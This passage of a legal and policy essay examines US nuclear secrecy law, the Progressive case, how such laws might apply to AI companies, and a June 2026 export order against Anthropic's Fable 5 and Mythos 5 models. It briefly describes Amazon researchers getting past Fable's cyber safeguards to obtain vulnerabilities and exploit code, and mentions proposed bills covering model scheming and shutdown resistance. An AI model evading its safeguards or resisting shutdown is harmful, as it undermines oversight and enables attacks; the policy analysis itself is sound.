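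### What the case left undecided

The government sought only to prevent disclosure, and it did so for six months. It did not claim to own Morland's article or the ideas in it, and Sewell had been willing to let most of the text appear. Warren's order about notes and copies came closest to a claim on the magazine's property, but the magazine kept the notes and copies.

The case settled very little law. Warren's opinion does not bind other judges, and he granted only a preliminary injunction, for which he had to find only that the government was likely to win. Still, a federal judge was willing to apply the Atomic Energy Act to a private writer and to stop publication in peacetime. Warren also held that the danger would have justified an injunction even without the Act. If other judges accepted that, the government could seek a similar order over another dangerous technology without waiting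 for Congress. But that point was unnecessary to the result, and no court has had to follow it.

No appeals court ruled on whether the Constitution allows information to be born secret, or on the claim that technical writing deserves less protection than political writing. DeVolpi and colleagues think this suited the government, because Hansen's letter let it withdraw with the born-secret reading "undamaged". They suspect that officials had wanted a precedent from the start, and some evidence supports this. The day after the restraining order, Energy Secretary James Schlesinger phoned several newspaper editors. Anthony Day of the *Los Angeles Times* asked whether he was acting because of the precedent or because of the article itself, and Schlesinger answered, "Both. Either would be sufficient."

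The magazine's editors wrote in the November issue that they would have won the appeal if the government had not cut it short. They may have been right, given how much public material had turned up by September. But the judges could have ruled for the magazine on the ground that the information was no longer secret, leaving the born-secret question open.

### Was the restraint justified?

Bethe and Kidder debated this in ten letters between April and July 1979, which Morland (2002) made public in *The 1979 Bethe-Kidder Correspondence*. Each side's case is stronger in the letters than in the court papers because the two men answered each other's points.

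Bethe did not claim that secrecy would last for ever, but he believed in "defense in depth" and wanted to keep the first barrier for as long as possible. He accepted that building a hydrogen bomb took much more than an idea. He was worried about countries with competent scientists and some industry, such as South Africa and Argentina, whose physicists might not find the main idea unaided. France had excellent physicists and badly wanted a hydrogen bomb, yet by his count it took ten years to get there from its first atomic bomb (the tests, in 1960 and 1968, were about eight and a half years apart). He also worried that an article that made the hydrogen bomb look easy might persuade a government that had decided against nuclear weapons to think again. Kidder had arranged for him to see a classified letter of 1977, which reported that German scientists already knew of a key idea through their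 work on laser fusion. Bethe called that a slow leak and said Morland's article would be a blow-out.

The best argument for the injunction is that it would delay disclosure. Even a secret that is sure to come out can be worth keeping for five years, and the injunction would do the magazine fairly little harm if it could make its political case without the technical passages. Warren thought it could, and the Argonne scientists had told the editors after first reading the draft that many of the details did not seem relevant to Morland's argument.

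Kidder replied that Bethe was assuming a foreign government could be dangerous yet put little effort into its research. A government serious about hydrogen bombs would assemble good physicists to search the literature systematically. Kidder thought they would have no chance of missing the published articles he had sent Bethe, or of failing to draw the right conclusion from reading them together. If the secret was as vital as three cabinet secretaries had sworn, it made no sense to assume that other countries would search for it amateurishly. He also doubted that knowing the idea would sway a government's decision, because a reliable hydrogen bomb needs a series of tests that the whole world would notice and might punish. The lawsuit had also made public that a man with an undergraduate degree in economics had found the secret, which encouraged anyone else who wanted to try.

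Bethe asked whether the government should then let people publish any major military secret for fear of drawing attention to it. Kidder said no, provided the government could show that the information was both major and secret. If it was going to fail that test, it would have done better to let the article appear without comment.

In his last note, Bethe wrote that he still disagreed about France but that on two of the published items, "you are right." Kidder reads this as an admission that the secret had been public for years, but Bethe may only have been conceding specific points that Kidder had made about those two items in his previous letter. One was that the diagrams in an encyclopedia article counted as classified under the government's own guide. The note came too late to affect the injunction, and neither side showed it to the court.

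The evidence that came out by September supported Kidder's argument about this article. Hansen had reconstructed the material as a hobby, and a government laboratory's report had been on an open shelf. Bethe could still be right in general, since his argument would be much stronger for information that really was secret. The government seems to have picked a poor secret to defend. Bethe's fear is hard to check against later events, because a country that had learned something from the article would have had no reason to admit it.

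DeVolpi and colleagues disagree with both parties. They write that the magazine exaggerated in claiming that the bomb had no secret left, and that the government acted as though almost nothing had leaked in thirty years. They think Morland's material was worth essentially nothing to another country without official confirmation. They would keep a system for classifying official data, but they see no national security reason for the Atomic Energy Act to cover what people deduce from public information.

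Morland wrote some twenty years later that most people who remember the case, but never read the article, believe he published instructions for building a hydrogen bomb in a garage. He calls the article "essentially an anti-nuclear diatribe". A speaker from the Wisconsin Project, a group that works against the spread of nuclear weapons, was more concerned about such information. In *Seminal Issues as Viewed through the Lens of The Progressive Case*, his remarks for an anniversary of the case, he said that the difficulty was now keeping information about the bomb in, no longer getting it out. He cited Libya, which had bought a workable bomb design, and wanted the press to push governments to guard such designs better.

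## How far the secrecy laws reach into an AI company

Congress passed both secrecy laws long before AI companies existed. As written, they give the government little power over a company that trains a model with its own money, unless the company applies for a patent, takes on classified work or has a model that can produce nuclear secrets.

### Patents and defence contracts

The Invention Secrecy Act affects an AI company only when it files a patent application, so it does not reach training methods that the company keeps as trade secrets. Google, for example, applied in 2017 for a patent on the transformer, the network design behind most current language models. Its researchers published the design within weeks, and a secrecy order would have had to arrive before then to keep it secret.

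The foreign-filing rules leave this gap open. They apply to a company that tries to avoid American review by filing abroad first, but a company that files nowhere needs no licence. The rules also don't cover inventions made at an overseas office, although the host country may have its own secrecy law, as Britain does.

If an AI company did receive a secrecy order, it would find the order awkward to obey. The owner of an invention must not mention the order to foreigners who already know of the invention, and at an AI company these may be researchers working on the same code. The company would have to stop discussing the method with them without telling them why.

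Ordinary classification requires the government to have a stake in the information, and a defence contract can supply one. If the Air Force pays a company to adapt a model for planning missions, the Air Force can classify the adapted weights and the test results. The company's original commercial model remains private. In practice the boundary may be hard to find, because engineers who fix a fault for the Air Force will want to use the same fix in the commercial version.

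Government contract work also makes a secrecy order more likely. The House Committee on Government Operations found in 1980 that officials regarded classified content as "necessary and sufficient" for an order on a patent application from the government or a contractor, so an AI company that applied to patent something from its classified work could expect an order almost automatically.

### When a model produces nuclear secrets

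The Atomic Energy Act could apply to an AI company that has no government contract and files no patents. The Act defines Restricted Data as "all data" on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material, or the use of that material to produce energy, except what the government has declassified. The definition does not depend on who or what produced the data. On the born-secret reading, a workable atomic weapon design is Restricted Data as soon as a chatbot generates it.

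Most of a model's answers about nuclear physics are harmless, because the government declassified the underlying facts long ago. The difficult case arises when a model combines scattered public facts into something new. The government claimed in the *Progressive* case that a writer could create secrets this way. Morland spent six months on his article. A capable model might do similar work in minutes for any customer, possibly without anyone at the company ever reading the result.

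The ban on disclosure that Judge Warren applied to the magazine requires "reason to believe" that harm will follow, and a company that had never tested its model might honestly have none. If its own testers had seen the model produce weapon designs and it released the model anyway, its defence would be much weaker, which gives companies an unfortunate incentive not to test.

The Act's criminal provisions cover documents and other items "involving or incorporating" Restricted Data. If a model reliably produced a secret design, the government could argue that its weights incorporated that design, even though nobody could find it by reading the numbers. If a court agreed, everyone with access to the weights would need a security clearance, and a law about nuclear weapons would control a general-purpose product. The company could answer that the weights are no more a bomb design than a physics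 library is, or it could try to train the nuclear knowledge out of the model. No court seems to have considered this argument.

The Energy Department's procedures would also be hard to apply to an AI company. The Secretary or Deputy Secretary could manage a personal decision about the SILEX enrichment process, but not about each of the millions of answers a popular model gives every day.

An AI company can't easily check its model's answers without the department's help, because the detailed guides to what is secret are classified and few of its staff have clearances. Salem (2025) reported in *NNSA teams up with AI company* that Anthropic was working with the national laboratories and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department that maintains the nuclear stockpile. They were building a tool to detect when an AI system gives out nuclear weapons knowledge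 that someone could misuse.

### The ATOMIC Act

Representatives Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, and Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, want to make this kind of cooperation a duty. Their bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act* (2026), or ATOMIC Act, would have the department set up a programme to evaluate advanced AI for nuclear risks. Maloy introduced it with Jacobs on 27 July 2026, and the House's record lists it only as introduced.

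Deseret News (2026) gives the bill's definition of an "AI nuclear incident", which includes any of the following:

- A model generates information or assistance likely to help someone unlawfully develop, acquire or use a nuclear weapon or nuclear material.
- A model generates Restricted Data.
- Someone loses control of nuclear weapons, material or facilities.
- A foreign adversary or terrorist organisation gains unauthorised access to such a system or interferes with it.
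- A model engages in "scheming behavior" relating to nuclear weapons, materials, facilities or stockpiles.

The second item seems to imply that a machine's output can be Restricted Data. According to its sponsors, the bill would not change the Atomic Energy Act's definition of Restricted Data. If it passed, though, the government could cite that item as evidence that Congress understands the Act to cover such output.

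Researchers at the national laboratories would test whether users can get around a model's safeguards, whether it behaves deceptively and whether it reveals sensitive nuclear information. Developers would have to give them secure access and technical information, according to *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). The programme would last seven years. The department would report to Congress within a year and then annually, including on whether further legislation was needed. The bill also promises to protect trade secrets.

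The published descriptions differ on who would have to take part. Jacobs's office says the bill applies only to developers that have invested at least $2 billion in AI over the previous five years. Deseret News gives very heavy use of computing power as an alternative test, and reports that the bill defines advanced AI by a threshold of 10^26 floating-point operations. (The newspaper adds "per second", probably by mistake, since such thresholds normally count all the operations used in training.)

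Andrew Caprio, an aide to Maloy, told Deseret News that testing large developers would in effect test smaller ones, because many of them train on the large companies' models. His example was DeepSeek, a Chinese company that he said had copied American models' answers. The argument is only partly convincing, because DeepSeek has published training methods of its own, and anyone who downloads a model's weights can retrain it to remove the safeguards that a laboratory tested.

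Of the five claims, the bill makes the one for disclosure to the state. Caprio said it was "not putting guardrails" on AI and that Congress would discuss those later, whereas Jacobs called its measures "common-sense guardrails". The department would also be testing a technology it promotes. Exchange Monitor (2026) noted that a week earlier the White House had announced plans to invest $5 billion in the Genesis Mission, which uses AI for science at the Energy Department and other agencies. A separate Senate bill, S. 2938, would have the department evaluate AI risks in general, according to Congress Docket.

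### The problem of knowledge

A born-secret rule binds people from the moment the information exists, but officials cannot enforce it until they learn of the information. In the best-known nuclear cases, they learned of it because someone told them. The centrifuge companies and Keith Brueckner approached the Atomic Energy Commission themselves, and a professor passed on Morland's article. Others may have worked out similar secrets and kept quiet, and the rule would not have alerted the government to them.

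An AI company can hide a discovery more easily than a centrifuge company could, because the discovery may never leave its computers. Inventors normally know what they have invented, but an AI company can fail to notice a discovery, because developers learn what a new model can do by testing it, sometimes months after training ends. A born-secret rule for dangerous capabilities would therefore bind employees who didn't know they had a secret. If the rule required "reason to believe" that harm would follow, as the Atomic Energy Act does, it could hardly punish them for talking.

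The government has so far relied mostly on developers' cooperation. President Trump's June 2026 order created a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of models and deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) describes the result as an "early look" for the government.

The *AI Incident Reporting Act*, a U.S. House bill from Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, would make some disclosure compulsory. According to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, the Commerce Department would decide which models were capable enough to pose significant risks. Their developers would have to report dangerous activity within seven days of discovering it. Such activity includes theft of weights, attempts by a model to resist shutdown, and evidence that a model could speed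 up the development of more powerful ones. In the most serious cases, Commerce would have 48 hours to tell congressional leaders.

The government would learn more from a reporting requirement than from a secrecy rule, at least about what developers had already found. Combining the two could make both less effective. A company that expected its report to bring a secrecy order would have a reason to delay the report, or to avoid the test that might make one necessary.

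### Andreessen's account of 2024

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, says Biden administration officials told him they could classify the mathematics behind AI. He met government officials in May 2024 and later called the meetings "absolutely horrifying", according to TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was ‘very scared’ after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024). He made the claim about classification that December in an interview with Bari Weiss for The Free Press, *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*. By his account, he objected that the government could not restrict mathematics that was already public, and the officials replied that the government had classified whole areas of physics during the Cold War and would do the same to the mathematics of AI if it decided it needed to.

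His partner Ben Horowitz gave a milder version in February 2026 (*A Conversation with Ben Horowitz*, AWG 2026). Horowitz had argued that AI is mathematics, so regulating models meant outlawing some mathematics. A White House official replied, "Yes, we can do that," and said the government had done it to nuclear physics in the 1940s. In this version, the official was responding to Horowitz's description of regulation, and claimed a power without announcing a plan to use it.

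Neither version names the official or includes a reply from the Biden administration. When the interview circulated again in 2026, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, responded "True" and added that some of Biden's AI staff had gone to work for Anthropic. MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative advocacy group, reported his post. Sacks had not served under Biden, so his agreement adds little evidence about what anyone said in the meeting.

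If the official meant that existing law lets the White House do this, he was wrong. Nuclear secrecy rests on a statute, and no similar statute covers AI. Even the nuclear statute did not make whole branches of physics secret, since physicists kept publishing basic nuclear research after 1946. Cryptography is a closer precedent for mathematics. The National Security Agency withdrew from its two best-known secrecy disputes over cryptography and then relied on authors to submit their papers voluntarily.

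### What a born-secret law for AI would require

Congress could still pass such a law, and would probably start from the Atomic Energy Act. Defining the secret would be much harder than it was for nuclear weapons. A ban on disclosing "all data" about training advanced AI would follow the nuclear wording most closely, but developers use many of the same methods to train a translation program and a model that can attack computer networks. The ban would therefore make much of the daily work at universities and ordinary software companies secret.

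Congress could instead use a threshold of computing power, as the ATOMIC Act does. Companies could easily tell whether they had crossed it, but researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing, so a fixed threshold would miss more of the dangerous models each year. A definition based on capability, such as any method that enables a model to break into well-defended computers, would target the danger more directly. However, a researcher could not know whether a method was secret until someone had tried it, and by then might have discussed it with many colleagues.

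People who work with Restricted Data need security clearances. A similar rule for AI would cover anyone who could copy the weights or knew the secret training methods. For a leading developer, that could mean most of its technical staff and some employees of its cloud provider. Background checks can take months, which is about as long as developers take to replace their best models.

Foreign staff would face the greatest difficulty, because the United States normally gives clearances only to its citizens. The June 2026 export order against Anthropic showed how much an AI company can depend on foreign researchers. Those who could not get clearance would have to change jobs, and some would return to their home countries, where American courts could do little to stop them from sharing what they knew. An agreement with allied governments might help. Australia and the United States made one for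 SILEX, but it covered a single process, while AI companies recruit from all over the world.

The law would also have to deal with published research. In 1946 Congress was protecting information that was already mostly secret, because the government had run the wartime bomb project and controlled its records. Much of AI research, by contrast, is public, and so are the weights of many capable models. Congress could exempt everything already published, but officials would then have to decide when an improvement to a published method was new enough to be secret. Authors would need to have their papers reviewed before publication. A researcher who ignored the reviewers could go to prison, unlike the cryptographers who voluntarily submitted papers to the National Security Agency.

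A company that kept its weights and methods secret could still reveal something by selling access to its model, because a rival can train another model on the answers. To prevent this, the law would have to restrict customers as well as researchers.

**Computing hardware.** The Commission got much of its power over the nuclear industry from owning the fissionable material. Advanced AI chips resemble that material in some ways, because few companies can make them and the largest models need so many that the data centres are hard to hide. A government could require a licence to own more than a certain number, much as the 1954 Act required licences for reactors.

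The similarity between AI chips and fissionable material is limited. The government made nearly all the fissionable material in the country in 1946, so taking title to the rest cost it little. Private companies own most AI chips and use them for many other purposes, and a government that took the chips would have to pay for them. Controlling chips also does less to limit the spread of a finished model than to limit its training. Every bomb needs its own fissionable material, but a company can easily copy a model's weights and run them on far fewer chips than it used for training. Licensing might prevent a company from training a dangerous model, but it would be much less useful once the weights had leaked.

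### The comparison with nuclear weapons

The case for a born-secret law depends largely on whether AI is dangerous in the way that nuclear weapons are. Some senior officials think it comes close. In *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit* (Ratcliffe, 2026), CIA director John Ratcliffe told a technology audience on 30 June that it would not be misplaced to call the capabilities of the most advanced models "akin to digital nuclear weapons". He said the comparison had come up in conversations with the President's other advisers. The Straits Times' *CIA boss compares cutting-edge AI to nuclear weapons* described the remark as a tacit defence of the administration's recent controls on AI releases, which critics had called de facto licensing.

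Ratcliffe wanted the CIA to buy AI from private companies more quickly, and he warned against waiting for a "risk-free approach". He did not propose a secrecy law. His comparison supports the view that the government has an interest in these models, but it does little to show which of the five claims the government should make.

On The a16z Show, Andreessen Horowitz's podcast, the technology analyst Ben Thompson noted that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has repeatedly compared AI to nuclear weapons. Thompson argued that anyone who makes this comparison must think through what would happen if a private company developed nuclear weapons. A government would not leave such a company alone. This is a strong reply to a developer that uses the comparison to stress the dangers of AI but expects the state to treat it as an ordinary software company, though the argument doesn't do much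 to show whether the comparison is right.

A born-secret rule does have one advantage over an order, because it applies before officials learn of a discovery. Officials can issue an order only after they learn of it, and a researcher can put a paper online the same afternoon. Under a born-secret rule, a researcher who stumbled on a simple way to make any model attack power stations would have to ask permission before publishing. Hans Bethe's argument for delay in the *Progressive* case would apply here too. Even a few months of secrecy could give the owners of power stations time to repair their systems, provided someone was allowed to warn them.

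In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Rebecca Gibbons (2026) argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. Gibbons accepts part of the comparison, because both technologies give single individuals enormous responsibility. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that may eventually harm millions of people. But the harm from AI comes later, when many people misuse the released model. Nuclear weapons have no equivalent to this public release.

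This difference weakens the case for a born-secret rule, though her article is not about such rules. Secrecy about a bomb's design makes it harder for others to build the bomb. A criminal who uses an AI model over the internet needs neither its weights nor its training methods, so even keeping both perfectly secret would not make the model any safer. Against that danger, restriction, which controls who may use the model, would help the government more than secrecy. Secrecy does more against a foreign government or rival company that wants to build a similar model.

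Horowitz objects to nuclear secrecy itself. He says it failed because the Soviet Union obtained the American bomb design "part for part", and he wonders whether it also held back physics. But spies took the design from the wartime project, before Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, so the episode is better evidence about the danger of theft than about the effect of silencing private researchers. Horowitz offers no evidence that secrecy held back physics, and acknowledges that he does not know what remains classified.

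### Whether code and weights are speech

A born-secret law for AI would also face a First Amendment challenge, and the closest precedents are two cases about encryption software from the 1990s.

As a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish its source code. The State Department told him he needed an export licence because the program counted as a munition, and he sued in 1995. In 1999, two of the three judges on a federal appeals panel ruled for him in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*. They reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. They held that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint because the rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline for a decision and did not let applicants challenge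 a refusal in court.

The full appeals court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case. The government then relaxed its encryption rules, and the rehearing never took place. The 1999 opinion is not binding precedent, though people often cite *Bernstein* as the case that established code as speech.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Cleveland, wanted to put encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department let him export a printed book chapter containing code but required a licence for the same code in electronic form. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But because code can also operate a computer, the court chose a less demanding test than the one for an ordinary ban on publication. The government must show that its rule serves an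 important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and restricts no more speech than necessary. The court did not decide whether the export rules passed, because the government had changed them by then.

That test can be a real obstacle, but governments do pass it. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but still upheld an order against posting it online. The order was lawful because it targeted what the program did rather than any idea it expressed.

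A ban on publishing AI training methods would probably face the stricter test, something like Justice Stewart's from the Pentagon Papers case. A paper that explains a method is ordinary scientific writing, and the government would be suppressing it because of what readers might learn. The *Progressive* case gives the government some support, but it concerned a weapon whose effects nobody disputed.

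Weights are harder to classify. Nobody can learn an idea by reading a trillion numbers, as a programmer can by reading source code, and the *Bernstein* panel did not extend its ruling to software that only machines can read. But researchers study weights to find out how models work, and share them so that others can check their results. A court might therefore give weights some protection under the *Junger* test. The government could meet that test more easily, particularly if it could show that a model had a specific dangerous capability and that no milder measure would prevent the harm.

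A born-secret law could fail either test because of its procedure. Like the licensing rules in *Bernstein*, it would bar people from speaking before any official had made a decision, so Congress would need to add a quick review and a right of appeal. A developer would have a much weaker speech claim against a rule about who may use its model, because it can sell access over the internet without publishing the weights or the methods.

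## The June 2026 export order against Anthropic's models

In June 2026 the US government restricted who could use two commercial AI models built by Anthropic. It imposed the restriction under export law in a letter to the company, and needed neither of the secrecy laws. The restriction lasted 18 days, and no court ruled on whether it was lawful.

### The voluntary framework of 2 June

Ten days before the letter, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 gave agencies 60 days to set up the classified cyber tests and the voluntary framework. The director of the National Security Agency would decide, after consulting other officials, which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

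Under the framework, a developer could ask the government whether a model qualified. If it did, the developer could give agencies up to 30 days of early access and work with them to choose the "trusted partners" who would get the model next.

The government was therefore asking for early disclosure and a say in who used a model first. Just Security, an online journal on national security law, noted that the order does not define a trusted partner. The order also does not specify how long the partners' early access lasts or what happens to the government's own access after the 30 days.

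Two days before the letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a stricter system with "mandatory testing by a qualified third party", according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other risks. He also thought the government should be able to block a model if the tests showed it was too dangerous, provided the law protected companies from political favouritism.

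### From release to restoration

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which the company considers better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 was for the public, while Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, was only for a small group of organisations that defend important software. Fable 5's safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests and answers that might help an attacker. Less than three months earlier, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic had thought no existing safeguards were good enough for a public release.

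Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way past some of Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The host of the podcast ChinaTalk said that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had phoned someone in the administration about it on Thursday 11 June.

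At 5:21 the next afternoon, Anthropic received an is-informed letter signed by Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security uses such letters to tell one company that named exports now need a licence. The letters take effect immediately, without the public notice and comment that usually come before a new regulation. The bureau had previously used them to block sales of advanced chips to China, according to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026).

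Bloomberg obtained a copy of the letter and described it in a report that News Times carried as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). "Until further notice", Anthropic needed a licence to send either model abroad or to give any "foreign person" access, wherever that person was. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary. The regulations do not count lawful permanent residents as foreign persons, but the letter still covered Anthropic employees on temporary visas.

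Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality at login, so it turned off both models for everyone that night. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said it would comply but disagreed with recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people over one narrow flaw. The government had given it only "verbal evidence" of the problem.

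On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's analysis on Mondaq, he exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. He did not mention Fable 5. On 30 June Commerce lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day.

In his letter ending the controls, which Reuters saw and DW summarised, Lutnick said that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively and to cooperate with the government. The company gave a fuller account of its undertakings in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026):

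- Agencies will get expanded early access to any model that materially advances capabilities relevant to national security, and to its safeguards. Anthropic staff will work alongside the government's testers.
- Anthropic will tell the government about significant jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards) and patterns of misuse, and will share its threat reports before publishing them.
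- It will set up teams to work on government priorities and provide a significant amount of computing power for government testing and research.
- It will work towards a voluntary security standard for all leading developers.

Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but interferes with harmless coding requests more often. The company describes its commitments as a mixture of existing work and new proposals, so it is hard to tell how many resulted from the order. Still, it made them while the government was keeping Anthropic's best product off the market. The centrifuge companies of the 1960s had similarly agreed to the Atomic Energy Commission's terms when they needed its permission to do business.

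### The two legal grounds

Lutnick cited two sources of authority. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets the bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a "military-intelligence end use" or "end user" in certain countries, including China and Russia.

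The second ground does not match what Lutnick ordered. He applied the restriction to every foreign person in the world, so it covered a Canadian programmer as well as a Russian intelligence officer. He did not identify any military-intelligence use. Mayer Brown's lawyers accept that the models' reported abilities give some factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services, but they know of no precedent for a worldwide rule on these grounds.

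Both provisions concern the export of an item that export law already covers. To apply them to customers using Fable over the internet, Commerce had to read the law in two new ways, treating the model as a covered item and remote access to it as an export.

Export law covers goods, software and "technology", which means information needed to develop, produce or use some other item. Model weights fit this scheme best, because anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. The Biden administration put certain weights on the control list in January 2025, but the Trump administration abandoned that rule in May. Lutnick's letter instead named the models themselves, apparently for the first time, but he did not explain which other items they were needed for.

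**Remote access as an export.** In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau said that remote use of software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. All three opinions were still on its website when Lutnick wrote. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the bureau power over remote access. The bill's supporters presumably thought the bureau lacked that power, though Congress sometimes passes a law only to settle a doubt.

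Access inside the United States may also count as an export, because the law treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person on American soil as a "deemed export" to that person's country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that answering someone's question does not release the model. The bureau explained in 2016 that seeing an item briefly, or being able to get access to technology, does not necessarily amount to a release. Fable's users never see its weights, architecture or source code.

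The essay anticipates that Commerce would point to distillation, the training of a rival model on another model's answers. If customers can extract a model's abilities this way, selling access to it could amount to releasing it. The essay compares this with object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. A skilled engineer can, with much work, derive source code from it, yet the rules on deemed exports don't cover object code. The legal analogy is good, but the practical difference could be large, since Anthropic has complained that Chinese developers copied its models' abilities by distillation.

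Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, suggests another argument, that an individual answer might count as technology if it contained information needed for a cyberattack with controlled software. But Lutnick restricted the models without mentioning particular answers. This argument would support a ban on dangerous answers, but it would justify cutting off all foreign access only if Anthropic's safeguards could not stop those answers.

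The government had a much stronger legal case for applying the rule to Anthropic's foreign employees who could access the weights themselves. But enforcing it against them could do the most harm because, as Rozenshtein notes, some might be the researchers needed to fix the safeguards. Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign staff two weeks after his first letter.

Other legal routes also had problems. The government's Russia sanctions already cover some cloud services, but the statute behind them does not let officials control "informational materials", which may well include a model's answers. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could publish a temporary entry on its control list, with technical thresholds for the models that concern it, so that developers would know in advance which models needed a licence. But this would not settle whether remote access is an export.

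### The security case

David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, publicly made the government's case. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks said a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak that enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Sacks said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw Fable, and reluctantly turned to export controls when Anthropic refused.

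The reason for acting quickly was that Fable and Mythos are the same model, and only Fable's safeguards kept the public from using abilities that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release without them. If someone had found a general way past those safeguards, criminals and foreign intelligence services could have started using it within hours. An immediate licence requirement would then have been more useful than a regulation that took months.

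Anthropic maintains that nobody had found such a method. Its June statement describes the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, which revealed a few minor, known vulnerabilities. In later tests, three other models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model that Anthropic tested, including its much smaller Haiku 4.5, could write the one piece of exploit code. If those results are right, keeping Fable from foreigners denied them very little. But the results come from Anthropic, the company with the most to lose, as does the statement that government researchers agreed its safeguards were extremely strong.

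Even if the government was right about the facts, a rule about nationality was a strange way to deal with a jailbreak. An American criminal could use the same technique, and Lutnick's letter left Americans free to use Fable. The rule protected the public from American criminals only because Anthropic could not separate its customers by nationality. The rule also covered Mythos 5, whose users already had permission to work with fewer safeguards, so a way past Fable's safeguards gave them little they lacked.

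Critics also questioned the government's procedure and motives. CEPA, a foreign policy think tank, complained that the government had "reviewed and cleared" Fable before its launch, then helped cause its removal after a single company complained. Anthropic claims only that officials helped test the safeguards in the weeks before release. The digital rights group EFF saw the order as retaliation against a company that was already fighting the Pentagon in court over military uses of its models. Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber abilities, which gives this suspicion some support. The Transformer essay *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* objected that officials had just created a voluntary review but bypassed it for the "least answerable instrument" they had.

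### Legion's lawsuit

One of Anthropic's customers sued over the export order, though Anthropic itself did not. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company whose software helps lawyers draft documents and manage cases, filed *Legion LegalTech v. United States* in the federal court in Washington on 23 June. Some of the company's developers were Canadians working from Canada.

Legion relied on its contractual right to use Fable. It mainly claimed that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It also argued that the model counts as informational material, which sanctions law protects. The company asked the court to set the directive aside and planned to seek a preliminary order against its enforcement. It called its losses "immediate, irreparable, and existential", saying it could not regain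 the ground it would lose to competitors while Fable was unavailable (NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access*). Arthur Rothrock, the chief executive, said he was also worried that the government could do the same to another developer, such as OpenAI.

Legion voluntarily dropped its claims after Commerce lifted the controls, Sawicki (2026) reported on 7 July in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*. The court never decided whether a model is a controlled item or whether remote access is an export, so Commerce can use both readings again. The Damnjanovics' secrecy order went unreviewed in much the same way.

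### Compared with a secrecy order

| | Patent secrecy order | June export order |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A defence agency, acting through the Patent Office | The Commerce Secretary |
| What brings it about | A patent application | A warning about a product already on sale |
| What it forbids | Telling others about the invention | Giving foreign persons access to the model |
| Reasons given to the owner | Usually very few | None in the letter, some in conversation |
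| Duration | One year, renewable without limit | "Until further notice"; in practice 18 days |
| Ways to challenge it | Petition, then appeal to the Commerce Secretary | Licence application, negotiation or lawsuit |
| Payment | Damages under section 183, if the owner can prove a loss | No special right to payment |

An export order is more flexible than a secrecy order because it doesn't depend on a patent application. Anthropic could not have avoided the order by keeping its methods as trade secrets. Commerce has to know about a product first, but Anthropic was selling this one to the public, and Amazon supplied the warning.

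Anthropic was much freer to fight back than an inventor under a secrecy order. It could disclose the directive the same day, explain its objections and publish tests of the disputed technique. Publicity had also helped Davida and Nicolai, the inventors of the two cipher devices.

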